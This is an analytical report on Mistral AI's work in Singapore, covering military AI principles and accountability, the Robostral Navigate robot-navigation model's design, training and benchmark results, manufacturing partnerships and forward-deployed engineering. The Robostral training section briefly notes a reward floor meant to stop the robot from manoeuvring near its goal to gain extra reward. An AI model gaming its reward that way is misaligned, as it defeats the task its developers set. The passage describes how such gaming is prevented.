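Over-reliance is harder to fix with better software. A commander who has found the tool right fifty times will probably check the fifty-first plan less carefully. DSTA wants AI because of time pressure, which also makes people skip checks. A planning tool that saves 100 minutes makes a mission safer only if officers spend some of that time checking its plans for mistakes.

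### Responsibility for military use

Singapore announced national principles for military AI in 2021, well before it worked with Mistral. Singapore's submission to the United Nations sets them out:

| Principle | Risk | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Unexpected behaviour | Define the intended uses; developers and users answer for outcomes |
| Reliable | Errors and inaccuracies | Test to a level that suits the use; reduce bias |
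| Robust | Attack or manipulation | Design for hostile conditions; document development |
| Safe | Failure where lives depend on the system | Protect nearby people and property too |

These cover the main dangers of a planning tool, but only in general terms. They set no maximum error rate and do not specify which decisions a person must make. GovInsider's *Singapore’s defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity* (2025) reports that DSTA was working with industry and universities on ways to verify autonomous systems. That work might eventually supply some of the detail. In *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, Ng (2024) told a summit in Seoul that Singapore also endorsed an international "Blueprint for Action" on military AI. The blueprint is not legally binding.

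Officials have since grown more worried about autonomy. In July 2026, a month after DSTA agreed to develop agents with Mistral, Singapore warned at a symposium that technology was becoming an "actor in its own right" in military operations, according to CNA's *Singapore warns technology becoming 'actor in its own right'* (2026).

"Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). He argues that a defence ministry has more legitimacy than a supplier to make those choices, and he accepts responsibility only for choosing whom Mistral works with. Defence brings in 10% to 15% of Mistral's revenue, and the company has active contracts for the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces.

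Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) forbids using the company's hosted products to generate content related to weapons development or warfare, but it does not cover models on a customer's own machines. An officer could therefore plan a mission on a ministry server without breaking Mistral's rules, but might break them by doing the same work with its public chatbot.

Anthropic took the opposite approach and tried to stop the US government from using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which led to a legal fight with the Pentagon. A ministry that wants sovereign AI will prefer Mistral's position because no foreign company can veto its plans, but this also means that nobody outside the government checks how it uses the model. Mensch's view is also in tension with Singapore's first principle, under which developers share responsibility for outcomes. The two are compatible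 if Mistral is responsible for defects in the model and the ministry for the orders it gives, but neither has published such a division of responsibility.

In a May 2026 encyclical, Pope Leo XIV called for tighter limits on military AI, with traceable decisions, meaningful human control over lethal action, and international rules to slow the arms race. The Next Web's *Mistral’s Arthur Mensch directly rebuts Pope Leo on AI in warfare* (2026) reports Mensch's reply that Europe needs military AI because its adversaries already use it. That is a reason to have the technology, but it leaves open how much control people should keep over it. A planning assistant can meet the Pope's first two demands fairly easily if it records its sources and an officer approves the plan, but an armed drone that picks its own targets could not meet the demand for human control. DSTA's agreement with Mistral covers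 navigation and doesn't mention weapons, though AFP notes that Mistral's smaller models could go into drones and weapons systems.

Mensch told AFP that Mistral builds guardrails to stop a model from taking unreasonable actions, and that it always deploys its systems where people can unplug them. That safeguard suits a server at headquarters, but people can't reach a drone that has lost its radio link, so DSO and DSTA would have to build the limits into the aircraft before it takes off.

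## Robot navigation and the robotics programme

Mistral's main evidence that it can build models for robots is Robostral Navigate, which it announced in July 2026. The 8-billion-parameter model steers a robot using a written instruction and images from one ordinary colour camera. Rival systems got their best results with several cameras or with sensors that measure distance. The paper *Robostral Navigate* (Majumdar, Sooriyarachchi, Tibi et al., 2026) argues that every extra sensor makes a robot more expensive and reduces the number of machines a model can work on.

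### From a sentence to the wheels

Three programs run one after another, each faster than the last:

| Program | Input | Output | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robostral Navigate, 8 billion parameters | The instruction and the camera frames so far | The next place to go | Once every 2 seconds |
| Path policy, 121 million parameters | That target, two camera frames, the robot's height and radius | 30 small movements covering the next second | 10 times a second |
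| Motion controller, specific to the robot | The small movements | Motor commands | 100 times a second |

Suppose somebody tells a robot to leave a lobby, follow the corridor to a supply room and stop in front of the second shelf. Mistral AI's *Introducing Robostral Navigate*, the launch post, has an example much like this. While the robot can see the lobby door, the large model points to a spot in the camera picture near the door. If the robot has to turn round, no pixel in the picture corresponds to the place it should go, so the model gives a distance and direction instead. Its output therefore has two forms:

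Target in view: (u, v, Δx, Δy, Δθ)

Target out of view: (Δx, Δy, Δθ)

Here u and v are the target's coordinates in the picture, and Δx and Δy are how far the robot should move forward and sideways, in metres. Δθ is how far it should have turned from its current heading by the time it arrives. For example, (2, 1.5, 25°) means moving 2 metres forward and 1.5 metres to the left while turning 25 degrees left. When the robot reaches its destination, the model outputs STOP.

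Pointing to a target in the image makes it easier to use one model with many cameras. Distance is hard to judge from a single picture, because a small chair nearby can look the same as a large one further away. A different lens changes where a door appears in the picture, but the model only has to mark the door. The target was out of view in about 10% of the training examples. In the other 90%, the team trained the model to give distances as well as the target's pixel, as practice for cases where it has to rely on distances alone.

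The robot keeps moving while the large model computes, so each target refers to a slightly old picture. The path policy receives both that picture and the newest one, so it can allow for the movement between them. It is a diffusion model, which refines random numbers step by step into a path. At a walking pace of one metre a second, the robot would cover two metres between targets, and the policy would replan its path 20 times. If a person steps in front of the robot, the small path policy has to react first.

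### Training in simulation

The team trained the model on about 2.4 million simulated routes through 350,000 virtual scenes, including offices, homes, shops and outdoor areas. To prepare it for different machines, they varied the robot's height between 0.4 and 1.8 metres, along with its width and its camera's height and tilt. Each route came with an instruction, the frames along the way and the correct output at every step.

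The ordinary way to train on such a route is to make a separate example of every step, containing all the frames up to that point. The first example has one frame, the second has two, and so on. The team put the whole route into one sequence instead. For a route of T steps, the costs are:

Separate examples: 1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2 frames

One sequence: T frames

Saving: (T + 1)/2

Majumdar and colleagues report that this cut training tokens 22-fold and training time from months to days. If frames account for nearly all the tokens, the reduction factor for a route of T steps is (T + 1)/2, so a 22-fold reduction corresponds to routes of roughly 43 steps.

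Packing a route into one sequence puts the correct answers to earlier steps before the later steps. The correct answer is the furthest visible point on the route, which often stays the same for several steps. A model could therefore do well in training by copying the previous answer and ignoring the picture, but a real robot has no correct answer to copy. The team prevented this copying with a mask that limits what the model can use for each answer. At the third step, it can use the instruction and the first three frames, but neither of the first two answers. The training signal is then identical to that of separate examples.

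A model that has only copied perfect routes has not learned what to do after a wrong turn. The team therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model controls a simulated robot and learns from the results. They used 35,000 tasks that the model could not yet complete reliably. Its reward at the end of each attempt was:

R = −max(2, d)

where d is the distance from the robot to the goal in metres, measured along a path it could travel. The training algorithm, CISPO, compares several attempts at the same task. If four attempts end 1, 2, 5 and 9 metres from the goal, their rewards are −2, −2, −5 and −9, with an average of −4.5. Training makes the choices in the first two attempts more likely and those in the other two less likely, with the strongest push against the last.

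The 2-metre limit stops the robot from manoeuvring near the goal to collect a slightly higher reward. It also means this stage doesn't teach the robot to stop closer than 2 metres, which matters if the robot has to face a particular shelf.

The Light Origins Team chose practice tasks differently for its rival model, described in *LightNav-0* (2026). It concentrated on tasks that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, but kept a few that the model always solved, to preserve what it had learned. With Mistral's narrower choice of tasks, reinforcement learning still raised Robostral's success rate by about four percentage points on each of the two main benchmarks.

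### Results on the two benchmarks

Those benchmarks are R2R-CE (Room-to-Room in Continuous Environments) and RxR-CE (Room-Across-Room), which has longer instructions and routes. Both place a simulated robot in a scan of a real building and give it an instruction. The standard tests use buildings kept out of training and have 1,839 episodes for R2R-CE and 3,669 in English for RxR-CE, according to *X-Nav Technical Report* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The robot succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the destination.

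The strongest rival at launch was Qwen-RobotNav, from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team trained it on 15.6 million samples (*Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report*, 2026). It predicts eight positions in metres instead of a pixel, and it can use one or more cameras.

| Model | Cameras | R2R-CE success | RxR-CE success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotNav, 4 billion parameters | One | 66.9% | 71.3% |
| Qwen-RobotNav, 8 billion parameters | One | 65.7% | 73.4% |
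| Qwen-RobotNav, 8 billion parameters | Several | 72.1% | 76.5% |
| Robostral Navigate, 8 billion parameters | One | 77.4% | 75.1% |

On R2R-CE, Robostral succeeded in about 190 more episodes than the best single-camera Qwen model, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. It led that model by only 1.7 points on RxR-CE, where Qwen's larger model with several cameras outperformed Robostral. The larger Qwen model lost more than six points on R2R-CE when limited to one camera, so Robostral's result without the extra cameras is impressive.

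A second measure, SPL, also takes account of detours. A success counts in full only if the robot took the shortest route, and otherwise counts as

shortest length / actual length

A robot that reaches its goal after travelling 12.5 metres when 10 would have been enough scores 80%, and one that fails scores zero. Robostral's average score on R2R-CE was 74.2%, close to its success rate, so it rarely took long detours when it succeeded.

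Majumdar and colleagues used a pathfinder from the simulator to move the robot from one target to the next, so the scores measure how well the large model chooses targets, but not whether the 121-million-parameter policy can reach them without hitting anything. The pathfinder should also have improved SPL by keeping the path between targets short. MELIOR-A, one of Huang and colleagues' own models, outputs every 25-centimetre step and every turn itself, without a pathfinder's help.

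Mistral's launch post gives a success rate of 76.6% on R2R-CE, with about 400,000 training routes in 6,000 scenes. Its later paper gives 77.4%, with 2.4 million routes in 350,000 scenes. Mistral does not explain the differences, but it had predicted in the post that more training would raise the score.

According to the post, reinforcement learning added 3.2 points, so the model must have scored 73.4% beforehand. In the paper, the earlier score is the same but the gain is 4.0 points. The additional 0.8 points, or about 15 episodes, therefore probably came from more reinforcement learning or from choosing a different saved copy of the model. Retraining the model on six times as many routes would probably have changed the earlier score too, so the post may have counted only part of the data.

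The paper's 77.4% is also the highest score the training run reached on this set of episodes. If the team chose this saved copy of the model because of its score, the figure slightly overstates the model's performance. The much larger lead over Qwen would remain after correcting for this.

The Decoder's *Mistral enters robotics with Robostral Navigate* reports a success rate of up to 79.4% on R2R-CE, which it describes as a test in unknown environments. However, the 79.4% comes from the part of the benchmark with buildings that also appear in the training set.

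### What simulation leaves untested

A benchmark episode is much easier than most real errands. Huang and colleagues, who work on humanoid robots, note that an episode covers 10 to 15 metres inside one building, where nothing else moves. The camera stays at a fixed height, and the robot carries out every step exactly as commanded. Real robots have wheels that slip or cameras that sway as they walk, and people get in their way.

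Stopping within 3 metres is also a generous definition of success, since a delivery robot that stops 3 metres from a door may be on the wrong side of a corridor. Huang and colleagues tested one of their models in a digital copy of an office lobby, where the target was a row of vending machines. The model finished within 3 metres of the target in 80 of 100 episodes, but within 1 metre in only 20.

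Mistral has run Robostral on real robots. Its launch post includes a recording of a long route through a working office, and the company says the model can cope with people and obstacles it was never shown. Majumdar and colleagues tested it on two robots, the Galaxea R1 and the much smaller Hiwonder JetAuto, using the same weights for the large model and the path policy on both. This is good evidence that the model can transfer between robots. But they do not report how many runs they tried, how many succeeded or how often the robots hit something, so nobody can compare the real success rate with the simulated one.

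Both of those robots have wheels, but according to the launch post, the model also runs on legged and flying robots. The claim about flying robots is harder to accept without measurements, because the tallest simulated robot was 1.8 metres high and the model's outputs have no term for vertical movement. DSTA's drones would need separate software to control altitude, and probably further training on aerial views.

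Rivals' evidence from real buildings is little better. Huang and colleagues sent a humanoid robot from an office lobby to a shop next door. In one run it covered 96.6 metres in 3 minutes and 24 seconds, including a 24-second wait for a car and pedestrians. The robot completed the route with both of their models, but they report only one run with each, and their system used a laser sensor as well as cameras.

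### Later models

LightNav-0, released in August, did not outperform Robostral. It succeeded in 68.5% of episodes on R2R-CE and 73.6% on RxR-CE, a respectable result for a model with half as many parameters. The Light Origins Team claims the best single-camera success rates on all ten of its public simulated tests, but its comparison table omits Robostral, even though its report discusses Mistral's training method.

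In October, Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026) published *NavGPT-3*, which presents an 8-billion-parameter navigation model that uses four camera views. The model scored slightly below Robostral on R2R-CE but seven points above it on RxR-CE. The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to do the planning, giving it a map and the ability to send the robot back to places it had already visited. This complete system beat Robostral on both benchmarks. On RxR-CE it matched the 90.4% success rate of human followers, although the people took an older version of the test that did not allow continuous movement.

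In *NavRSI*, Dai, Lian and colleagues (November 2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to one colour camera and let it choose every step and turn, instead of using a specially trained navigation model. Most of their work went into the harness, the program that controls what the model sees and when. A second AI model studied failed runs on training routes and repeatedly rewrote the harness. The final version warns the model when the view has barely changed after a forward move, which usually means something is in the way. It also makes the model look around and check its location before it stops.

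| System | Month in 2026 | Cameras | R2R-CE success | RxR-CE success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robostral Navigate | July | One | 77.4% | 75.1% |
| LightNav-0 | August | One | 68.5% | 73.6% |
| NavGPT-3's navigation model alone | October | Four views | 76.9% | 82.4% |
| NavGPT-3 with GPT-6 Astra | October | Four views, plus depth | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| NavRSI with GPT-6 Astra | November | One | 85.6% | 89.0% |

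Robostral therefore held the highest success rate on R2R-CE for about three months. It still has the highest SPL there, at 74.2% against NavRSI's 73.6%, perhaps partly because of the pathfinder. It also remains ahead of the other small, single-camera models in these comparisons on both benchmarks.

The harder question for Mistral is whether robots will keep needing specialised navigation models. In a test on 100 R2R-CE episodes, Zhou and colleagues' small model alone succeeded 71% of the time. GPT-6 Astra with the map and return tools succeeded 83% of the time, and 82% with the small model added. The small model no longer improved accuracy, but it let the robot take a new action every 0.78 seconds on average, compared with every 6.2 seconds when GPT-6 Astra made every decision. A robot moving continuously at one metre a second would travel more than 6 metres between GPT-6 Astra's decisions.

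Large models are also expensive and slow to run. Dai and colleagues measured an average of $0.42 and 313 seconds per episode on a sample of RxR-CE, so a robot making 200 such trips a day would cost about $85 and need more than 17 hours. NavRSI was also less successful on another benchmark, NavRAG-CE, where it completed only about 40% of 100 episodes, though this was still more than the other systems Dai and colleagues ran on them.

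*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) covers a wider range of robot tasks and reaches a similar conclusion about practical use. In simulation, the researchers gave the model up to ten times the normal number of steps, which greatly improved its results on some handling tasks because it could correct its mistakes. On eight real robot set-ups, safety and mechanical limits often ruled out that many attempts. In tests where the simulated world kept moving while the model reasoned, its information about its surroundings could be out of date before it acted. A small, fast model like Robostral should be less affected by such delays.

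### Robotics in Singapore

Neither the paper nor the launch post mentions Singapore. Mistral AI says it built Robostral in-house, starting from its own model for locating objects in pictures. The 14 core contributors include Guillaume Lample, the company's chief scientist, but the paper does not list a work location for any of them. Some may have been in Singapore, but Mistral did not make its office there a science hub until four months after announcing Robostral, so Robostral is little evidence of what the hub can do.

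HTX's agreements with Mistral to work on robots also predate the model. The 2025 memorandum covered embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts through a robot or other physical machine. HTX has a Humanoid Robotics Centre, which would be an obvious place to test a navigation model. However, no joint robot model or test result appears to be public, and Mistral's publications on Robostral do not mention HTX or the centre.

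Robotics is one of the three fields at Mistral's Singapore hub, but accounts of the opening do not describe a particular robot, research question or test site.

A local team could usefully adapt a navigation model to the buildings where it has to work. Huang and colleagues did this for their office lobby. They scanned it, generated 500 routes in the digital copy and trained a small add-on to their model by low-rank adaptation, a method that needs little compute and that Forge also offers. When trained on perfect routes alone, the model finished within 3 metres of the goal in only 40 of the 100 test episodes. Adding examples of how to recover from mistakes and when to stop doubled that number and reduced the episodes ending in a collision from 52 to 3. HTX could do the same for a checkpoint or a police station while keeping the scans on its own machines.

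To do this with Robostral, HTX would need the weights, and Mistral does not seem to have released them. The launch post has no download link, and Mistral uses it to invite interested customers to talk to the company. HTX would presumably have to negotiate a private contract, as it appears to have done for the base of Phoenix. The alternatives may be easier to obtain, since the Qwen-RobotNav report links to a public code repository and Zhou and colleagues have promised to release all their models and code.

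An agency that had the weights could probably run Robostral on the robot itself, because the weights take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fit in the memory of a single GPU.

The most accurate single-camera system so far, from the NavRSI project, has a closer documented link to Singapore than Robostral does. Bin Zhu of Singapore Management University led the project, and two of the other six authors also work at the university. But the project's best result depends on GPT-6 Astra, a closed American model, so a police robot that used it would have to send pictures from inside Singapore's buildings to an outside supplier.

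## Models for high-tech manufacturers

Mistral has said less about manufacturing in Singapore than about the hub's other two fields. In September 2026, its website listed 42 customer stories under the heading *Bringing customers to the frontier*. The three from Singapore were from DSO, HTX and the defence ministry. Mistral has no public example of a Singapore manufacturer using its models, though a factory quietly testing one would not appear on the list.

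### What Mistral has agreed in Asia-Pacific

The two main manufacturing deals Mistral has announced in the region are in South Korea. One is with NAVER Cloud, the cloud business of the internet company Naver. Geoff Soon, Mistral's revenue head for Asia-Pacific, attended the signing on 7 July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, Mistral AI sign partnership to target manufacturing AI*.

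NAVER Cloud would offer Mistral's technology to Korean factories on its own platform, so the factories would not have to send their data abroad. Mistral AI's *NAVER Cloud accelerates manufacturing AI with Mistral* mentions spotting quality problems in real time and choosing components. Mistral calls these uses "proven", which can only refer to Europe. In Korea, the two companies had just held a workshop and begun planning a commercial service, according to 강 (2026), in *네이버클라우드, 佛 미스트랄AI와 제조 AI 혁신…“미국 빅테크와 경쟁*. MLex's *South Korea's Naver Cloud partners with France's Mistral on AI manufacturing* (2026) reports that the partners intend to start by adapting Mistral's work in European factories and also plan to supply factories worldwide.

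The other deal is with Samsung, which makes chips itself. Samsung (2026) plans to use Mistral Large and other Mistral tools to develop models that run on its own premises. It wants the models to stabilise yield, the share of working chips on a wafer, by detecting defects and tuning equipment. Samsung will proceed in stages and later extend the work to its whole chip division, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics, Mistral AI Form Strategic Partnership to Build Semiconductor-Specialized AI* (2026). The agreement is three months old, and Samsung has not yet published any results.

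Samsung's investment is weak evidence of how good Mistral's models are in a chip plant. 박 (2026) notes in *삼성전자, 미스트랄 4.7조 투자 주도…'AI 동맹' 확대* that Samsung also invested in Anthropic in May 2026 and is a memory partner in OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Mistral may buy Samsung's chips too, so Samsung had a reason to invest even if the factory models perform poorly.

### What ASML has done with Mistral

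ASML, which makes lithography machines that use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, has the longest record of working with Mistral. In September 2025, it invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, and the two companies agreed to "explore" the use of AI in ASML's products, research and operations (ASML, 2025). ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, also received an advisory seat on Mistral's strategic committee.

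By the following April, Mistral AI's *ASML and Mistral* (2026) listed three initial uses: catching software faults early, finding the causes of machine faults in logs, and automating technical documentation. In June, ASML (2026) reported some progress and added two more areas:

| Joint work | What ASML or Mistral has reported |
|---|---|
| Fault diagnosis | Early pilots identified certain errors more than 70% faster, as accurately as engineers |
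| Correcting chip patterns before printing | Early validation with one customer in January 2026 |
| Inspection with electron beams | Higher throughput, without a figure |
| Software reliability | An initial use |
| Technical documentation | An initial use |

The work on chip patterns concerns optical proximity correction, in which engineers change the pattern on the mask to compensate for the way light distorts very fine details. ASML has used AI for this for more than a decade, and Mistral is helping to improve the settings. ASML also reports gains from AI in its light sources and component design, but does not credit Mistral with either.

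The 70% is the only performance figure on Mistral's page for manufacturers, *Turn what only your engineers know into a lasting edge*. The page omits ASML's qualifications that these were early pilots and covered only certain errors. ASML does not say how many machines or faults were involved or how it measured the time. A 10-hour diagnosis would now take three hours if the time fell by 70%, but almost six if the speed rose by 70%.

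Diagnosis is also only part of a repair. If a machine is idle for 30 hours and engineers spend 10 of them finding the fault, cutting that search to three hours shortens the stoppage by 23%. That is still valuable in a chip plant, where one idle machine can hold up many wafers.

### Diagnosing a fault, step by step

ASML has not published the design of its diagnostic system. But it describes the data, and Mistral describes the tools, so it is possible to sketch how such a system would work. Suppose a machine stops at night with a positioning error:

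1. Ordinary software collects the error log, sensor readings and recent changes to the machine. It has to discard most of them. A terabyte of text is roughly 250 billion tokens, or 250,000 times what Mistral Large 4 can take in at once.
2. A search tool finds the relevant manual pages and service records of similar faults.
3. The language model reads this selection and proposes a few likely causes. For each, it should cite the log lines that support it and suggest a test.
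4. An engineer runs the cheapest informative test, such as measuring a voltage, before replacing anything.
5. The engineer records the confirmed cause, and the system can use it in later cases.

A language model is useful here because much of the evidence is text. One technician may have written "stage drift" where another wrote "alignment off again", and a keyword search would miss the connection.

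The manufacturer adapts the model by training it on the company's manuals and past cases. Mistral AI also offers tools that generate examples of rare situations. Engineers have to check these carefully, because the examples may include faults that the machine could never have. Old service records do not always show which part was broken, for example when a technician replaced three parts before the machine restarted.

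The manufacturer then needs its own test. It could hold back the most recent faults from training and require, for example, that the model's top three suggestions include the true cause in 90% of them. It should keep all records of a breakdown together, in either the training data or the test set, so that the model isn't tested on a breakdown it was trained on.

A wrong answer usually shows when the test comes back normal or the fault returns after the repair. Its cost depends on how soon that happens. Let t be the hours needed to get and test a suggestion, T the hours an engineer needs without the model, and p the chance that the suggestion is right. If the engineer starts from scratch after a wrong suggestion, the average time is:

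E = t + (1 − p) · T

With t = 3, T = 10 and p = 0.8, this comes to five hours. The model saves time whenever p is greater than t/T, which is 30% here, so it can be useful even if it is wrong fairly often.

Errors are worse when they look like successes. An engineer may replace the part the system suggested, and the restart alone may clear the fault for a week. If the system has already stored the case as confirmed, it will recommend the same useless repair next time. A sensible rule would be to count a repair as evidence only after the machine has run normally for a while.

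### Crash simulation at BMW

BMW runs thousands of virtual crashes a week and has kept more than a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of the results, according to BMW Group. It wants to use such data to train what it calls Large Industry Models. Unlike general-purpose AI, these models learn from engineering and simulation data, according to NAFEMS's *BMW Group and Mistral AI advance AI in crash simulation*.

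Mistral sells manufacturers surrogate models. A conventional simulation of a car calculates how each small piece deforms over many tiny time steps. A surrogate learns from finished simulations to predict the outcome directly, so engineers can compare many more designs. It is least reliable for designs unlike those in its training data, which may be the ones engineers are interested in. They therefore still need the full simulation and physical tests before approving a car.

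BMW and Airbus were among the main customers when Mistral launched its industrial engineering products in May 2026. The Next Web's *Mistral launches Industrial Engineering AI with Airbus, BMW and EDF* calls the customer list the most concrete part of the launch. Quartz (2026) notes that the financial terms of the Airbus and BMW deals were not disclosed, and ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* describes concrete contracts as sparse. BMW has published its aims for its project with Mistral but no figures for accuracy or time saved.

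### Why manufacturers keep process data on site

A chip maker's process data reveals what its chips cost to make. If a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 500 chips, each working chip costs $33 at a yield of 60% and $22 at 90%. A rival who learned the yield could work out how far the company can cut its prices, and a customer could use it to demand a discount. Temperatures, timings and gas mixtures are even more sensitive, because they could help a rival copy the process.

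South Korean law also makes it hard for Samsung to use its chip division's data with an outside AI service, 박 explains, because it protects many of the division's technologies as "national core technologies". Samsung had already banned ChatGPT in 2023 after a security incident, according to Digital Today.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told the Dutch newspaper FD in 2025 that neither ASML's secrets nor its customers' would ever leave the company. In a translation of the interview posted to *ASML CEO* on Hacker News, Fouquet expects all AI models to become similar in the long run and says Mistral was willing to adapt its model to ASML's needs. According to the interview's headline, ASML did not invest in Mistral for the sake of European strategic autonomy. A manufacturer may therefore want much the same installation as a defence ministry without caring whether the supplier is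 French.

Even when run on site, a model trained on process data may still reveal some of that data to anyone who can query it, so the manufacturer has to guard the model's weights as closely as the data. It also has to decide whether a model trained in one plant may be used in another, particularly if the plants serve competing customers.

### When a smaller model or ordinary software is better

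The best-documented factory AI in Singapore came from a local start-up, SixSense. Its system classifies defects at chip maker GlobalFoundries' Singapore plants, where inspection machines take thousands of pictures of wafers. Engineers used to sort these by hand into more than 200 types of defect. In tests, the system classified close to 90% of defects correctly and cut review time by about 26%, according to The Business Times' *How MNC partnerships with multinational companies help Singapore firms scale with AI* (2026). The article is branded content about the work of Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB), so it dwells on successes.

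At 90% accuracy, engineers can still check the system's decisions, but they cannot tell in advance which 10% are wrong. Average accuracy can also hide a dangerous weakness. If one type makes up 0.1% of all defects, a system that misses every case loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, even if that type ruins the whole wafer.

To be worth using for defect detection, a large language model would have to beat a small image classifier that does one task quickly on cheap hardware. Mistral seems to accept this, because it also offers manufacturers vision models adapted to detect defects and separate models for sensor readings.

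Some jobs don't need AI. A common rule for a steady process is to raise an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations from the average. If the readings follow a bell curve, about one normal reading in 370 will trigger a false alarm. That rate is fine for a measurement taken once an hour, but a sensor read every second would give a false alarm about every six minutes. In that case, a model that combines readings from several sensors may be worth its cost.

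Faster computers can also help a manufacturer more than a new model would. NVIDIA (2025) reports that Samsung made its lithography and chip-design simulations 20 times faster by running them on GPUs. A language model could help an engineer set up these simulations or explain an odd result, but it could not replace the calculations.

### What Singapore offers

Multinational manufacturers have long operated in Singapore, which gives Mistral potential customers and, Soon told Young, an existing pool of talent. Engineers who have spent years in a chip plant know which alarms technicians ignore and which service records they fill in carelessly, and model developers need to know both.

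The government also helps bring companies together. Since December 2023, Singapore has worked with companies to set up more than 50 "AI Centres of Excellence" across all industries, according to EDB's *Why Singapore is a hub in Asia for AI and tech innovation*. GlobalFoundries has an AI Centre of Excellence for manufacturing, and SixSense's chief executive, Akanksha Jagwani, credits EDB with helping start the two companies' collaboration.

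That collaboration is a useful guide to how long such work takes. SixSense met GlobalFoundries in 2019, and the system they developed together went into use in 2022. Mistral starts with finished models and far more money, so it may be faster. But much of the work lay in fitting the system into the factory's routines and making its decisions traceable enough for engineers to trust, and money speeds that up only a little. At SixSense's pace, a system begun when the hub opened would go into use in late 2029. Success would then help Mistral elsewhere, as it did SixSense, whose potential customers in Taiwan, the US and Europe no longer ask whether its system works in a busy plant.

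Mistral's work could reach Singapore sooner through ASML. According to IO+'s *ASML sees AI influencing every stage*, ASML already applies AI to production data at its customers' plants. If the diagnostic pilots become a regular service, a Singapore plant with ASML machines might benefit without its own agreement with Mistral.

Mistral's shareholders may make other chip makers more cautious. Samsung and GlobalFoundries both manufacture chips for other companies, so GlobalFoundries would want to be certain that nothing Mistral learned in its plants reached Samsung. Training on site keeps the data in the building, but Mistral's engineers would remember what they had seen. A chip maker in Singapore would probably want a contract keeping them off Samsung's projects for some time afterwards.

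## Engineers placed with customers, and the plan for 200 staff

Most of the people Mistral is hiring in Singapore will work directly with customers, which the industry calls forward deployment. A forward-deployed engineer works for the vendor but builds software for one customer at a time, after learning from that customer's staff how they do their jobs. Many software companies instead sell everyone the same product and leave installation to the buyer or a consultancy.

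Geoff Soon, Mistral's revenue head for Asia-Pacific, told Young, "Scientists do the models, the engineers do the agentic capability." The scientists prepare training data, adapt a model and test it. The engineers connect the model to the customer's databases and build agents and workflows around it. A workflow is a fixed series of steps, some done by the model and others by ordinary software or people. Mistral AI's *Services* also lists a deployment strategist, who runs the project from start to finish, and a deployment engineer, who keeps the system secure and running.

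Soon said that Mistral's recruits will help develop models, while engineers at other technology companies typically only fine-tune them. That description fits the work for DSO and HTX. But many customers won't need a new model, and their projects will be almost entirely engineering.

He also said that Singapore is "not a sales and marketing team". This is a little misleading, because the engineers help with the selling. Mistral AI's *Applied AI Engineer, Senior/Staff Devops/SRE*, an advertisement for a Singapore job, lists joining calls with potential customers among the duties and compares the role to that of a start-up's chief technology officer. Mistral AI's *Applied AI, Forward Deployed Machine Learning Engineer*, another Singapore advertisement, describes daily dealings with the customer's executives as well as its programmers. Involving engineers early makes sense, since the person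 who has to build a system can say what won't work before the customer signs, but it also takes up time that Mistral probably can't bill.

### A project from first use case to handover

Suppose a licensing agency receives 400 applications a day, and its officers spend much of their time writing to applicants about missing documents. If Mistral followed the steps it sets out for its services, the project might go like this:

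| Step | Who does most of the work | Result | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the use case | Strategist, agency managers | A target, such as halving the time to a first reply | Nobody has measured the current time |
| Prepare the data | Engineers, agency IT staff | Access to forms, rules and past letters | Old databases, poor scans, permissions |
| Build and test | Scientists, engineers | An agent that checks applications and drafts letters | Too few examples with known outcomes |
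| Put into service | Deployment engineers | A monitored system on the agency's machines | Security approval |
| Hand over | Engineers, agency staff | An agency that can change the system itself | The agency has assigned nobody to learn it |

The agent would read each form, compare the attachments with the list of requirements, look up the company's registration and draft a letter for an officer to approve. The team would first test it with an existing model on several hundred past applications. If the model missed documents because it didn't recognise local forms, the scientists could fine-tune it on corrected examples, but more training would not help if the scans were unreadable.

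Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, thinks projects stall most often in preparing the data. In *Why Enterprise AI Deployment Gets Stuck*, Chiang reports his argument that models are already good enough to be very valuable to companies, but that companies first have to do the "boring plumbing work" of sorting out connectors, data formats and permissions.

Permissions are one reason this work takes so long. An officer may be allowed to open applications from one industry but not complaints about another. If engineers give the agent an account that can open everything, it may quote a confidential complaint to someone who isn't allowed to read it. The connector therefore has to apply each officer's access rights to every search, including searches of old databases that have no simple way to check them.

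Lacroix's company, Mistral, sells this integration work, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. The argument is probably right about letters and forms, but it is less convincing for specialised knowledge, since HTX's tests found large differences between models on Singapore law.

Government customers also cause delays, and many months of paperwork may precede a six-month project. Mistral AI's *Solution Operations Manager*, an advertisement for a post in Singapore, lists procurement cycles and rules on where data may be kept among the reasons to adapt methods the company developed in Paris. The manager will also support the staff who answer government tenders.

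A practical test of the handover is whether the agency's staff can add a new type of licence without Mistral's help. The best public evidence that Mistral can pass on its skills comes from its project with DSO. Mistral reports that the project expanded what the laboratory's team can build independently, but does not specify which tasks the team has taken over. Mistral will also train HTX's staff under the 2026 master agreement, according to Tech Edition's *Mistral AI expands Singapore partnerships for secure AI deployment*.

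### What NCS and ST Engineering add

NCS, the IT services company owned by Singtel, specialises in systems integration, which means making new software work with what a customer already has. This is much of the plumbing that Lacroix describes. Under their memorandum of understanding, NCS and Mistral will combine this skill with Mistral's models for customers in healthcare, transport and telecommunications. NCS already knows many of these customers' systems, which Mistral would otherwise have to learn.

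NCS is also expanding its own version of forward deployment. On 29 October 2026 it opened an AI Mission Centre in Singapore, and it plans to triple its embedded AI engineers to more than 300, according to CNA's *NCS opens AI Mission Centre in Ang Mo Kio* (2026). At the same time, it announced projects with Changi Airport and the Institute of Mental Health. Both projects are in sectors covered by the Mistral memorandum, but this doesn't show that either uses a Mistral model.

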